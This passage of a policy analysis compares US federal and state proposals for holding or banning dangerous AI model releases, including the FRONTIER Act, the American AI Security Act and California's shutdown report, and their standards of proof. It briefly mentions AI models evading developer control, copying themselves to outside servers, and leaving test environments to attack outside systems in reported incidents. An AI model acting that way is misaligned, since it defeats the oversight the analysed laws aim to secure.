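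In practice, the burden of proof therefore fell on Anthropic. Once Lutnick had asserted the risk, the company had to persuade him otherwise, and a formal license application would have started with a presumption against approval. Anthropic fixed a flaw that it considered nearly harmless and let the government test the fix. Nobody had to show publicly that the unfixed flaw would have helped a foreign intelligence service.

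Published criteria for imposing the restriction would have mattered most if they had required officials to consider what the flaw added to existing tools. The Commerce Department would then have had to answer Anthropic's point about GPT-5.5 by showing that Fable 5 could do more or explaining why the comparison didn't matter. Anthropic has since proposed scoring such flaws on four measures: how much capability they unlock beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easily others could discover them. That would help the two sides discuss the same thing, but the proposal doesn't set a score at which a government should be able to act.

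With criteria for removal, Anthropic would have known what it had to achieve. For example, if new safeguards had been required to block the reported technique 99% of the time, CAISI could have checked the result and the restriction could have ended when Anthropic passed. This might not have shortened the 18 days by much, since building and testing the classifier took time. A badly chosen criterion could also have prolonged the restriction. If Anthropic had needed to show that nobody could get around its safeguards, Fable 5 might never have returned, because the company doubts that any developer can currently meet that standard.

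A government has good reason not to publish the details of a working attack, but this doesn't justify keeping the criteria secret, and it is an even weaker reason to withhold written evidence from the company that has to fix the flaw. Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and it later drafted its own bill. The FRONTIER Act has a clause that would make its procedure exclusive, which matters because new criteria would do little good if officials could still choose export law instead.

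The case is only indirect evidence about how a pre-release hold would work, because the models were already on sale. Legion said Fable 5 was integral to its platform, and a hold before June 9 would have spared it the sudden loss of a model it was using. But a hold might not have exposed the flaw, since the US government and others had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours before release.

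## The FRONTIER Act's 45-day and 90-day orders

The June export order had no end date, no criteria for removing it and no hearing. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model under a process that includes all three. The secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, follow it with a final order of 90 days, and renew the final order any number of times.

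Under the bill, a developer could launch a model without waiting for the government to examine it, unless the secretary stepped in. The secretary could do so before launch, because the power covers a model's development and its use inside the company as well as its release to customers. In the 30-day example, a provisional order would serve as the hold, a final order would extend it, and repeated renewals could turn it into a prohibition.

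An order could stop a model completely, or only for certain users, purposes or means of access, or only while specified safeguards were missing. The secretary could therefore limit a model to vetted customers, much as the FDA limited tradipitant to shorter trials. A developer that violated an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

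Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Trahan has since been revising the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the version she summarized on November 19 would let states keep AI laws more protective than the federal one, but no new bill text had appeared a week later. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that she wanted broader incident reporting and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

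Neither account mentions a change to the emergency orders, so the July text is still the best guide to section 8. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the bill if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January.

### What counts as an "imminent catastrophic risk"

The secretary can issue an order only if a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A second definition explains "catastrophic risk". It means "a foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

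- gives someone help that isn't publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

These definitions are fairly precise about the harm, but they don't specify how likely it must be. "Foreseeable" probably excludes dangers that nobody could have anticipated, and "material" presumably excludes trivial ones. But if a model had a 0.5% chance of causing a $2 billion blackout, one secretary could call that risk material because the damage would be so large, while another could dismiss it because the blackout would be so unlikely.

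The bill does refer to probability elsewhere. It requires the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization, a private company licensed to assess how well they control catastrophic risks. The verifier assesses whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both, but the test for an emergency order does not include this comparison.

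A model could therefore satisfy the verifier and still qualify for an order. Suppose a model will probably bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion in property damage. The expected damage is only $50 million, far less than the benefits, but a 1% chance of losing $5 billion could well be "material". The secretary might decide not to act, since the power is discretionary, but the bill doesn't require the secretary to weigh benefits. By contrast, the FDA has to consider what patients might gain when it judges whether a drug trial's risk is "unreasonable".

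The words "present or impending" are also ambiguous, because they describe the risk, not the harm. Read literally, they cover a risk today of a disaster several years from now, so almost every catastrophic risk from an existing model would be imminent. A developer could reply that this makes "imminent" pointless, and that a power to issue emergency orders is only for emergencies. The literal reading fits the definition better and avoids a weakness of the pesticide test, under which only harm during the legal proceedings counts. But the narrower reading is plausible enough that a court could adopt it.

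The definition also leaves unclear whether the capabilities of rival models matter. It excludes information that the public can get in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", such as a textbook but not a competing AI model. Anthropic's argument in June that other companies' models could find the same software flaws would therefore fail under this exclusion. Anthropic could still argue that its own model doesn't provide the kind of weapons assistance the definition requires, because help from a rival's public model is publicly available. Congress could easily settle the point by stating whether other AI models count.

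### Moving from a provisional to a final order

The evidence for an order might come from a verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a verifier that determines a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary can issue an order without a referral and isn't required to act on one.

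The table compares the orders the secretary could issue.

| | Provisional order | Final order | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion about the risk | A preliminary determination | A written finding with facts and reasons | A new written finding based on current facts |
| Technical assessment | Not necessary | Necessary if the secretary has published relevant methods | Necessary if the secretary has published relevant methods |
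| Maximum length | 45 days | 90 days | 90 days each, with no limit on the number |
| Hearing | Yes, if the developer applies within 10 days | None | None |
| Review by a court | None before a final order, except for certain constitutional claims | Yes | Yes |
| Publication | Not required | Required, with redactions | Required, with redactions |

Before issuing a provisional order, the secretary must normally notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The secretary can skip this step if the risk is too imminent, but must explain why in writing. Skipping it would be harder to justify for an unreleased model, because the developer could offer to postpone the launch during talks. It might be easier to justify if the danger came from the model's use inside the company.

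Provisional and final orders both require the model to present an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary must explain a final order more fully, which may expose a weak case, but the bill doesn't explicitly require stronger evidence for one.

The technical assessment could be a useful check, but the secretary may be able to avoid it. An assessment is required only if the secretary has published methods that bear on the finding, and section 8 doesn't require the secretary to publish any. A secretary who published none could issue a final order, and renew it, without a formal assessment.

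The secretary must also consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official the secretary would appoint, but doesn't need that official's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises a practical objection in its title. A barely established office would matter for section 8, because someone has to produce a defensible technical finding within a few weeks and repeat it every 90 days.

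After a provisional order lapses, the secretary can issue a second one covering the same or substantially similar activity only if it rests on facts "materially different" from those behind the first. If the biology test finished after the first order lapsed and showed that the model could help untrained people make a pathogen, that result would surely qualify, but the same unexplained run of the hacking test wouldn't.

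The second provisional order must rely on different facts from the first, but apparently those facts can predate the first order. If the first order relied only on the hacking test, the secretary could perhaps base the second on a biology result that was already available at the time. The bill is stricter with developers. If a developer asks again for an order to be lifted, the secretary can summarily reject the request unless it relies substantially on facts that arose after the earlier request or weren't reasonably available then. Congress could remove this difference by applying the same condition to the secretary's second provisional order.

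### How the deadlines work

The length of a provisional order depends on when the developer requests a hearing and how quickly the secretary decides. The developer has 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing. The secretary must then hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the request.

The order lapses on day 45 or seven days after the secretary's decision, whichever is earlier, unless a final order has already replaced it. The table shows three cases, assuming that the secretary waits as long as possible to issue the final order and that the first renewal lasts the full 90 days.

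| Event | Request on day 10, decision on day 40 | Request on day 2, decision on day 12 | No request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day for a final order | Day 40 | Day 12 | Day 11 |
| Provisional order lapses | Day 45 | Day 19 | Day 45 |
| Last safe day for a final order | Day 44 | Day 18 | Day 44 |
| Final order lapses | Day 134 | Day 108 | Day 134 |
| First renewal lapses | Day 224 | Day 198 | Day 224 |

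The last safe day to issue a final order is the day before the provisional order lapses, because a final order is valid only if a provisional order is in effect when the secretary issues it. The bill doesn't specify the hour at which a provisional order lapses, so a final order issued on day 45 might be too late.

In the second case, the secretary upholds the provisional order on day 12 and has until day 18 to complete the full written finding. If the secretary had used the full 30 days and decided on day 32, the provisional order would have lasted until day 39. A fast decision therefore helps even a developer that loses the hearing, because the government has less time to prepare the final order.

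This gives the secretary a reason to delay the hearing decision and the developer a reason to apply early. If the developer applies on day 1, the decision is due by day 31 and the order lapses by day 38, a week earlier than it otherwise could. The seven-day rule is presumably meant to keep the secretary from relying on a preliminary determination for longer than necessary after a hearing. A better rule might give the secretary a fixed number of days from the original order to make the full finding, whenever the hearing ends.

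Under section 8, a secretary who misses the hearing deadline risks losing the hold on the model. The secretary can't issue a final order until the hearing decision is complete, and the provisional order still lapses on day 45. The bar on repeat orders would then prevent the secretary from issuing another one on the same facts. Under the clinical hold rules, by contrast, a drug trial stays stopped if the FDA replies late.

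### Who has to prove what

The Act expressly places the burden of proof on the secretary only at the hearing on the provisional order. There, the secretary must give the developer "all information" behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The duty to share information would have helped Anthropic, which said it had received only verbal evidence before the June order. The clause makes no exception for classified material, so a secretary who relied on intelligence reports would apparently have to share them with the company.

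The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but elsewhere in federal law the phrase means only enough evidence to support a reasonable belief. Combined with a risk threshold that has no number, this standard could be fairly easy to meet. In the earlier example, the examiners saw a 30% chance that the safeguards would fail, which would create a 5% chance of an attack that shut down hospitals. If such an attack could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and the hearing officer considered a 5% chance material, the examiners' findings might be enough to support the order.

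The hearing also takes place inside the government, before the secretary or an officer the secretary chooses. A developer that loses can't go to court at this stage unless it claims that section 8 itself, or the secretary's position or authority under the bill, violates the Constitution. Other challenges have to wait for a final order. If the provisional order lapses without one, it could have bound the developer for 45 days, and it seems that no judge would ever decide whether the evidence was adequate.

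After the secretary issues a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge can set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the company ordinarily has to show that the agency's decision was unlawful, as Vanda failed to do in its case against the FDA. The secretary doesn't have to convince the judge that the model is dangerous.

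A provisional order doesn't need a technical assessment, so the secretary might finish one only after the hearing. The developer would then receive it with the final order and have no hearing in which to question the methods or the officials who used them. The developer could raise the problem in court, but judges usually give agencies a lot of leeway on technical questions.

The court must set a schedule within 10 days of the lawsuit and move as quickly as possible, but it has no deadline for a ruling. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. If the case takes more than 90 days, the secretary may already have renewed the order based on a new finding, which the developer would also have to challenge.

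The bill gives a developer no right to a hearing when an order is renewed. A developer can ask the secretary to lift an order, and the secretary must answer within 14 days and explain a refusal in writing. The secretary must lift the order if the model no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill does not assign the burden of proof for renewals or for requests to lift an order. In practice, the burden for a request would probably fall on the developer, since the order stays in place if the secretary remains unpersuaded.

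Every order must state the criteria for ending it and describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, so the developer would at least know what to aim for. The secretary could still choose criteria that are almost impossible to meet. The developer could then rely on the separate duty to lift the order once the danger has passed. However, the bill makes renewals reviewable in court but does not specify whether a refusal to lift an order is reviewable.

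### Could repeated renewals amount to a prohibition?

The secretary could keep a model off the market for years by renewing a final order every 90 days. If the final order came on day 44, three renewals would extend it to day 404, by which time the model may no longer be worth selling.

Each renewal of a 90-day order requires a new finding based on "the facts as they exist at the time of renewal", but those facts can be the same as before. The bill requires materially different facts for a second 45-day order, but not for a fourth 90-day order. A model's weights don't change in storage, so if the secretary considered it dangerous on day 44, the same tests could support the same conclusion on day 133.

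Unless the secretary provides otherwise, an order also covers any version that the developer makes by changing the original model's weights, as well as later models trained substantially on the original's outputs. The secretary doesn't have to make a separate finding about each successor first. This prevents a developer from evading an order by making a trivial change and renaming the model. But the order also covers a version that the developer has retrained to be safer, unless its terms exempt such versions or the secretary agrees to lift it.

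Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the secretary can renew an order "only on a fresh finding" and must lift it once its conditions are met or the risk has passed. If the secretary does nothing, the order ends, whereas the June export order would have stayed in force. The secretary must publish each renewal, send it to Congress within three days and be ready to defend it in court.

A fresh finding could also be more than a formality, because the danger depends partly on conditions outside the model. During a 90-day order, software companies might fix the weaknesses the model could exploit, or the developer might build a better filter for dangerous requests. A secretary who ignored such changes would struggle to explain the next renewal. The duty to lift an order also applies between renewals, so the developer wouldn't have to wait for the 90 days to end.

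These rules make a careless prohibition less likely, but they don't prevent the secretary from imposing one through repeated renewals. They also don't make the fourth renewal harder to justify than the first, though wrongly holding back a safe model would do much more harm by then.

The secretary might also try to restrict a model under another law. Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue to block an order that bypassed it. But the clause covers only restrictions imposed on that ground. An official who instead cited the risk that foreign military-intelligence services would use a model, as Lutnick did in June, could argue that section 8 didn't apply. Officials would have more room to make that argument if "imminent" were read narrowly.

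### Would an unresolved finding be enough?

An unfinished test couldn't justify an order by itself. The secretary must determine that the model "presents" an imminent catastrophic risk, and a missing test result doesn't show that. In the chemical-testing case, the D.C. Circuit treated "presents" as stricter than "may present". Section 8 also has no equivalent of the FDA's power to stop a drug trial for insufficient information.

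An unresolved finding could still form part of the case. Suppose early biology results showed that the model gave untrained people accurate help with most steps of making a dangerous pathogen, but the examiners hadn't yet tested the hardest step. Although the model might fail that step, the results so far could support a reasonable belief in a material risk of mass casualties. A provisional order would then last up to 45 days, long enough to finish a three-week test.

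If the test was still unfinished by day 44, the secretary could issue a final order only by finding that the evidence already showed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill wouldn't let the secretary extend the restriction to wait for the result, so it limits extensions based on doubt more tightly than the rules for new chemicals do. But if the early results didn't show such a risk, the secretary would have to allow the model's release, even if the unfinished test was the one most likely to reveal it.

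Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but asked for tools to make companies close gaps in their safeguards early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". That wording suggests a narrow reading of section 8, under which the disaster itself must be close. If that reading is right, the unfinished biology test would rarely matter, because even a bad result would show a dangerous ability, not an approaching attack. On the literal reading, the secretary would have much more of the power Fathom wants, but still couldn't require the missing test.

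The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat, even though they have a strong incentive to launch. This is a fair criticism of the bill's normal procedure, since a developer doesn't need the government's permission to release a model. It is less accurate for models that meet the emergency test, because the secretary can overrule the developer. How many of these decisions are left to developers therefore depends largely on how courts would interpret "imminent".

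Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees the Commerce Department's limited role as a strength. He wants private verifiers to make most of the technical judgements, with the department setting standards for them and intervening only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Capitol Releases quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Bullock was praising the bill as a whole, so his comment is weak evidence that the test for an emergency order is well drafted.

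King also points out that section 8 could fail to cover a dangerous model. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it. If a developer trained an equally capable model with fewer operations, the secretary couldn't issue an order against it, even with conclusive evidence that it was about to cause a catastrophe. King proposes letting officials lower the threshold, or covering any model that scores high enough on tests of dangerous abilities.

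## The American AI Security Act and other proposals to stop a release

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act would make developers delay releasing the most powerful models while the National Security Agency (NSA) examined them. Of the federal bills proposed in 2026, it comes closest to the 30-day hold in the example.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill on September 18 and introduced it on November 10 with Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), he had welcomed the June executive order as a step in the right direction but complained that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth". His bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats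 won majorities in both chambers in November, so a new version might get further.

### Thirty days, and perhaps thirty more

The bill would direct the Commerce Department to write the detailed regulations, in coordination with the NSA and the Defense Department. Before a model's first release, its developer would have to give the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and release plans. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

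The review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once, by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. A review could begin without anyone suspecting that the particular model was dangerous. The bill resembles the law on new chemicals in this respect, since that law makes every new chemical wait.

Neither account mentions anything officials must show to get the second 30 days. The bill may set no condition, or it may leave the condition to the Commerce Department's regulations. The EPA must publish a good cause to extend its review of a chemical. Without a similar requirement, an understaffed agency would have a strong incentive to take the full 60 days for every model.

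An unfinished test would therefore probably be enough to extend the hold. The biology test in the example would finish around day 51, during the second 30 days. Such a low standard is easier to accept because the government could extend the hold only once.

The government would have until day 60 to complete the required review. MeriTalk reports that the bill permits release if the government misses the deadline. Congress dropped a similar rule for new chemicals in 2016. The argument for the old rule is that a company shouldn't be held up because an agency is slow, but the most capable AI models may well take the longest to examine, which would make them the ones an overstretched NSA is most likely to let through unexamined.

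The deadline also gives the NSA a reason to declare its review finished before testing is complete. Suppose the biology test has run into problems and is still underway on day 59. The agency could let the time run out, or it could close the review that day by recommending that the developer wait for the result. If the law accepted that as a recommendation, the unfinished test could block the release indefinitely. Congress could prevent this by requiring every recommendation to be based on a completed test.

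### When a recommendation becomes a ban

Under this bill, a developer generally could not lawfully release a model without carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The published accounts don't mention any level of danger that the NSA must find before making a recommendation, or any standard of proof, hearing or appeal. As far as those accounts show, a recommendation to improve a filter slightly would be as binding as one to retrain the whole model.

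The table applies the reported rules to four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | When the developer could release the model |
|---|---|
| The NSA finishes by day 30 and recommends nothing | When the review ends |
| The NSA extends the review, finishes on day 51 and recommends a better filter | When the filter is in place |
| The government hasn't completed the review by day 60 | Once the deadline has passed |
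| The NSA recommends a change and the developer refuses to make it | No date |

If a developer refused to make a recommended change, a hold of at most 60 days would apparently become an open-ended ban. The developer could still end the ban by making the change, so it would be milder than a flat prohibition if the change were feasible, as Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 was in June. If no developer could make the change, the ban would in effect be permanent.

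Gottheimer seems to have the milder version in mind. In CBS News' *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, he says the government should test new models and tell developers either "This is OK" or "Make these changes". Those two answers cover most cases, but not a model that no available change would make safe, or a developer with good evidence that the change is unnecessary. A developer could presumably ask a court to review a binding recommendation under the general law on federal agencies, unless the bill rules that out. The developer might then find that much of the NSA's evidence was classified.

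Even developers that follow the NSA's recommendations could face repeated reviews. The NSA would also review models before release if the developer had substantially modified them, and retraining a model to follow a recommendation might count as a substantial modification and start another 30 days. The regulations could prevent this by exempting changes that the NSA had asked for.

Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, also argues for a mandatory check, objecting that the FRONTIER Act never requires anyone to decide before a model's public release whether to block it. The American AI Security Act would require the NSA to reach a view on every covered model by a deadline, though the agency could miss it.

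Sexton also wants any decision to block a model to be time-bound and, as far as possible, reversible. The review period meets that standard, but a recommendation that a developer has refused does not. He worries that giving an executive agency power over releases would invite political interference, and cites the order against Fable 5. Choosing the NSA does little to reduce that worry, because the agency is part of the Defense Department, and the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February.

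### Mandatory testing without a finding of danger

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, from July 2026, would also require developers to give the NSA access to their models at least 21 days before launch, but it wouldn't let the agency stop a release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that a developer could launch after the 21 days even if the NSA hadn't finished its tests, and could ignore the agency's advice. The bill has no standard for extending the hold because nobody could extend it.

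Warner's bill would still produce information that officials might use under another law. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would design the evaluations. Its members would come from several bodies, including the Commerce Department and the federal cybersecurity agency (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). A developer that withheld its model from the NSA could be fined at least $100,000 a day after a seven-day warning. If courts stayed near that minimum, a large company might rather pay than miss a launch.

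Senator Josh Hawley's S. 2938 would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's obligations to a new evaluation program in the Department of Energy, according to the text on Congress.wiki. The prohibition would depend on noncompliance rather than on a finding that the system is dangerous. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

Non-compliance is much easier to prove than a risk of catastrophe, because officials only have to show what the developer failed to do. The EPA relied on a similar power when it moved to suspend the weedkiller DCPA over a missing study. A ban for non-compliance could last until the developer complied, but a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had failed every test, unless another law stopped it.

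### Anthropic's draft would start with a judge

Anthropic has been offering members of Congress its own draft bill, Politico reported on October 16. Under the draft, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

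The larger difference is who would have to go to court. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend a model, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the secretary could issue an order and leave the developer to challenge it later.

The burden of proof would probably fall on the government, because a party that asks a judge for an order normally has to persuade the judge. The press accounts don't give a standard of proof. The usual default in federal civil cases is a preponderance of the evidence. Under that standard, the department would have to show that an imminent risk of the stated size more likely than not existed.

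The accounts don't mention a time limit either. Federal judges can usually issue injunctions without an end date and change them if the facts change. Under those rules, the government might need to win only one case to get a lasting ban, although the draft makes that first win hard. The developer would then have to return to court and show what had changed.

Going to a judge first needn't be slow, because federal courts can grant a temporary restraining order within a day or so when waiting would cause irreparable harm. But the department would need evidence at short notice, and that might come mainly from the independent evaluators in Anthropic's draft. They would examine each developer and its models periodically, and would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. The developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the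 result.

Anthropic's own bill would regulate it, so the company has an interest in making the government prove its case before stopping a release. Under such a rule, Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge before stopping Fable 5 in June. Anthropic's interest doesn't make the rule a bad one, since it would protect every developer equally. But the people a model might hurt had no part in writing the draft, and they would be the ones at risk if a judge waited for better evidence.

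The draft might not have prevented the June order. According to Politico, the draft prohibits "any other" federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model. Lutnick runs the Commerce Department, the only body the draft would authorize to seek a suspension. Unless another clause limits the department to asking a judge, a future secretary could try to use export controls again.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who had highly praised the FRONTIER Act, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other leading developers had done, but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. His comparison seems right about the power to stop a model,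 because the draft covers fewer kinds of weapon and gives the decision to a judge instead of the official who could act fastest. But requiring a judge is a weakness only if the judge is likely to be wrong or late, and a developer could reasonably see it as the draft's main strength.

In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported in September, citing Reuters, that Senate negotiators had discussed a draft that would let the government decide, before any lawsuit, to block certain models it judged unsafe. The company could then challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators hadn't published a text or settled how much power the government would have. Two of the three, John Thune and Ted Cruz, are Republicans, and their party will lose its majority in January, so the draft may change substantially or be dropped.

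### California's emergency shutdown

California could act before Congress does. In November its Government Operations Agency published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which recommends letting state officials order an immediate shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom announced the recommendations on November 18, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They have no legal force until the legislature enacts them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators can propose bills from December 7.

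An order would require either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which summarizes coverage by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes the evidence required as compelling. If that word accurately reflects the proposal, the state would need considerably more than the "adequate evidence" in the FRONTIER Act. But "compelling" isn't one of the usual standards of proof, and a court could place it anywhere from a preponderance of the evidence to clear and convincing evidence. A statute would do better to use an established term.

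The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court for a temporary injunction against it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, so they couldn't shut a model down if cutting off a few dangerous functions would be enough. The EPA's asbestos ban failed under a similar requirement, but officials facing an emergency would have far less time to study alternatives, so a sensible court would presumably expect less analysis from them.

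The loss-of-control ground could be much easier to meet than the catastrophe ground, because the reported version sets no minimum number of casualties for it. A model that copies itself to an outside server may be escaping human control even if nobody can say whom it will hurt, so the state might act without predicting a disaster. This fits the incidents behind the report, in which models left their test environments and attacked outside systems. How broadly the ground applies would depend heavily on how "serious" is interpreted.

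CalMatters describes the power as applying when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. If the legislature wrote that condition into the law, officials would have to show both the danger and the refusal. The state would then have no grounds for an order against a developer that agreed to postpone its launch while investigating the danger.

The state would have to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed, and its Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate every order afterwards. The accounts include no fixed end date or renewal, so an order could last as long as the danger did, although the developer could keep asking a court to end it. Anthropic's draft would override certain state laws, including some of California's, so a federal law based on it might also override a state shutdown power.

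### The AI Kill Switch Act waits for an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Reps. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face. The bill would also require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems if something goes wrong. According to a statement of support in a press release from Lieu's office, no current law guarantees that they can.

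The department would need to establish that an incident had happened, which is usually easier than proving a forecast. The reported terms don't require it to show that anything worse would follow. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, it could issue an order, and a company that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

The bill would be almost useless for holding a model before release. Broadband Breakfast reports that it covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and that an operator offering such a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A model awaiting its first release has earned nothing, so it would not meet the revenue requirement on its own. The department could try to treat a new model as part of an existing system, but whether that worked would depend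 on how the bill defines a system.

The definition of an incident also leaves a gap because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". So the attack in the 30-day example apparently wouldn't count, whatever it revealed about the model. The Hugging Face breach also began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI hadn't released. Lieu and Moran may have meant to spare companies from reporting every planned attack on a practice network. They could do that and still cover real harm by excluding only incidents that stay inside the test environment.

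### New York's abandoned ban

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, came closer than any of these proposals to banning dangerous releases outright. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban had no end date and didn't depend on an official reviewing the model. Developers would have had to judge the risk themselves, and the state attorney general could have sued a developer that judged wrongly.

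"Unreasonable" works tolerably well for the FDA because the agency explains its objection and the sponsor can respond before a trial begins. A New York developer might not have learned what the word meant until it was defending a lawsuit over a model it had already released. But the ban would have applied to every launch, including those no regulator knew about.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to replace much of it with language modeled on California's SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. The agreed changes removed the ban. Technology companies had lobbied against the original bill, and Hochul presented the change as a way to give the two states a common standard. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the two state laws as largely sharing their main definitions,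 including that of catastrophic risk.

### The proposals compared

In the table, "not reported" means that the published accounts of a proposal don't mention the point.

| Proposal | Trigger | Proof | Who decides | Length | Route to a lasting ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Planned release of a covered model, or release after substantial changes | None to start; not reported for the extension or for recommendations | NSA, under Commerce Department regulations | 30 days, plus one extension of 30 | The developer refuses, or can't carry out, a recommendation |
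| Secure AI Act | Planned release of a covered model | None | The developer, after NSA advice | 21 days | None |
| S. 2938 | Failure to comply with the evaluation program | Evidence of non-compliance | Not reported | Until the developer complies | Continued non-compliance |
| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Standard not reported; the government would have to persuade the court | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not reported | Possibly an injunction with no end date |
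| Senate negotiators' draft | A model that the government judges unsafe | Not reported | Federal government, with a challenge in court | Not reported | Not reported |
| California report | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Compelling evidence, as UA.News describes it | State officials, with a challenge in court | Until the imminent danger passes | The danger continues and no court ends the order |
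| AI Kill Switch Act | Serious incident outside structured testing | Standard not reported | Department of Homeland Security | Not reported | Not reported |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | No finding needed before the ban applied | The developer, then a court if the attorney general sued | No end date | The ban applied for as long as the risk remained unreasonable |

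## Who must prove the case, and how the proof must grow as an order lasts

The FRONTIER Act assigns no burden of proof for renewing an order, and the published accounts of the American AI Security Act don't mention any burden of proof. If Congress left such gaps in an AI law, general rules of administrative and constitutional law would fill some of them. Under those rules, the government usually has to justify an order, and it tends to need a stronger justification the longer a temporary order lasts.

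### The default rule for federal agencies

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how most federal agencies make decisions. Section 556(d) of title 5, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of a rule or order" unless a statute provides otherwise.

For decades lawyers disagreed about whether "burden of proof" in that sentence meant the burden of persuasion or only the burden of production, which is a duty to put forward some evidence. The Supreme Court settled on persuasion in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The Labor Department had been awarding benefits to injured workers whenever the evidence for and against a claim was equally strong. Under that rule, a judge had resolved a tie about the lung disease of Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner, in his favor. The Court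 held that a claimant must lose a tie, because the claimant is the one asking for an order.

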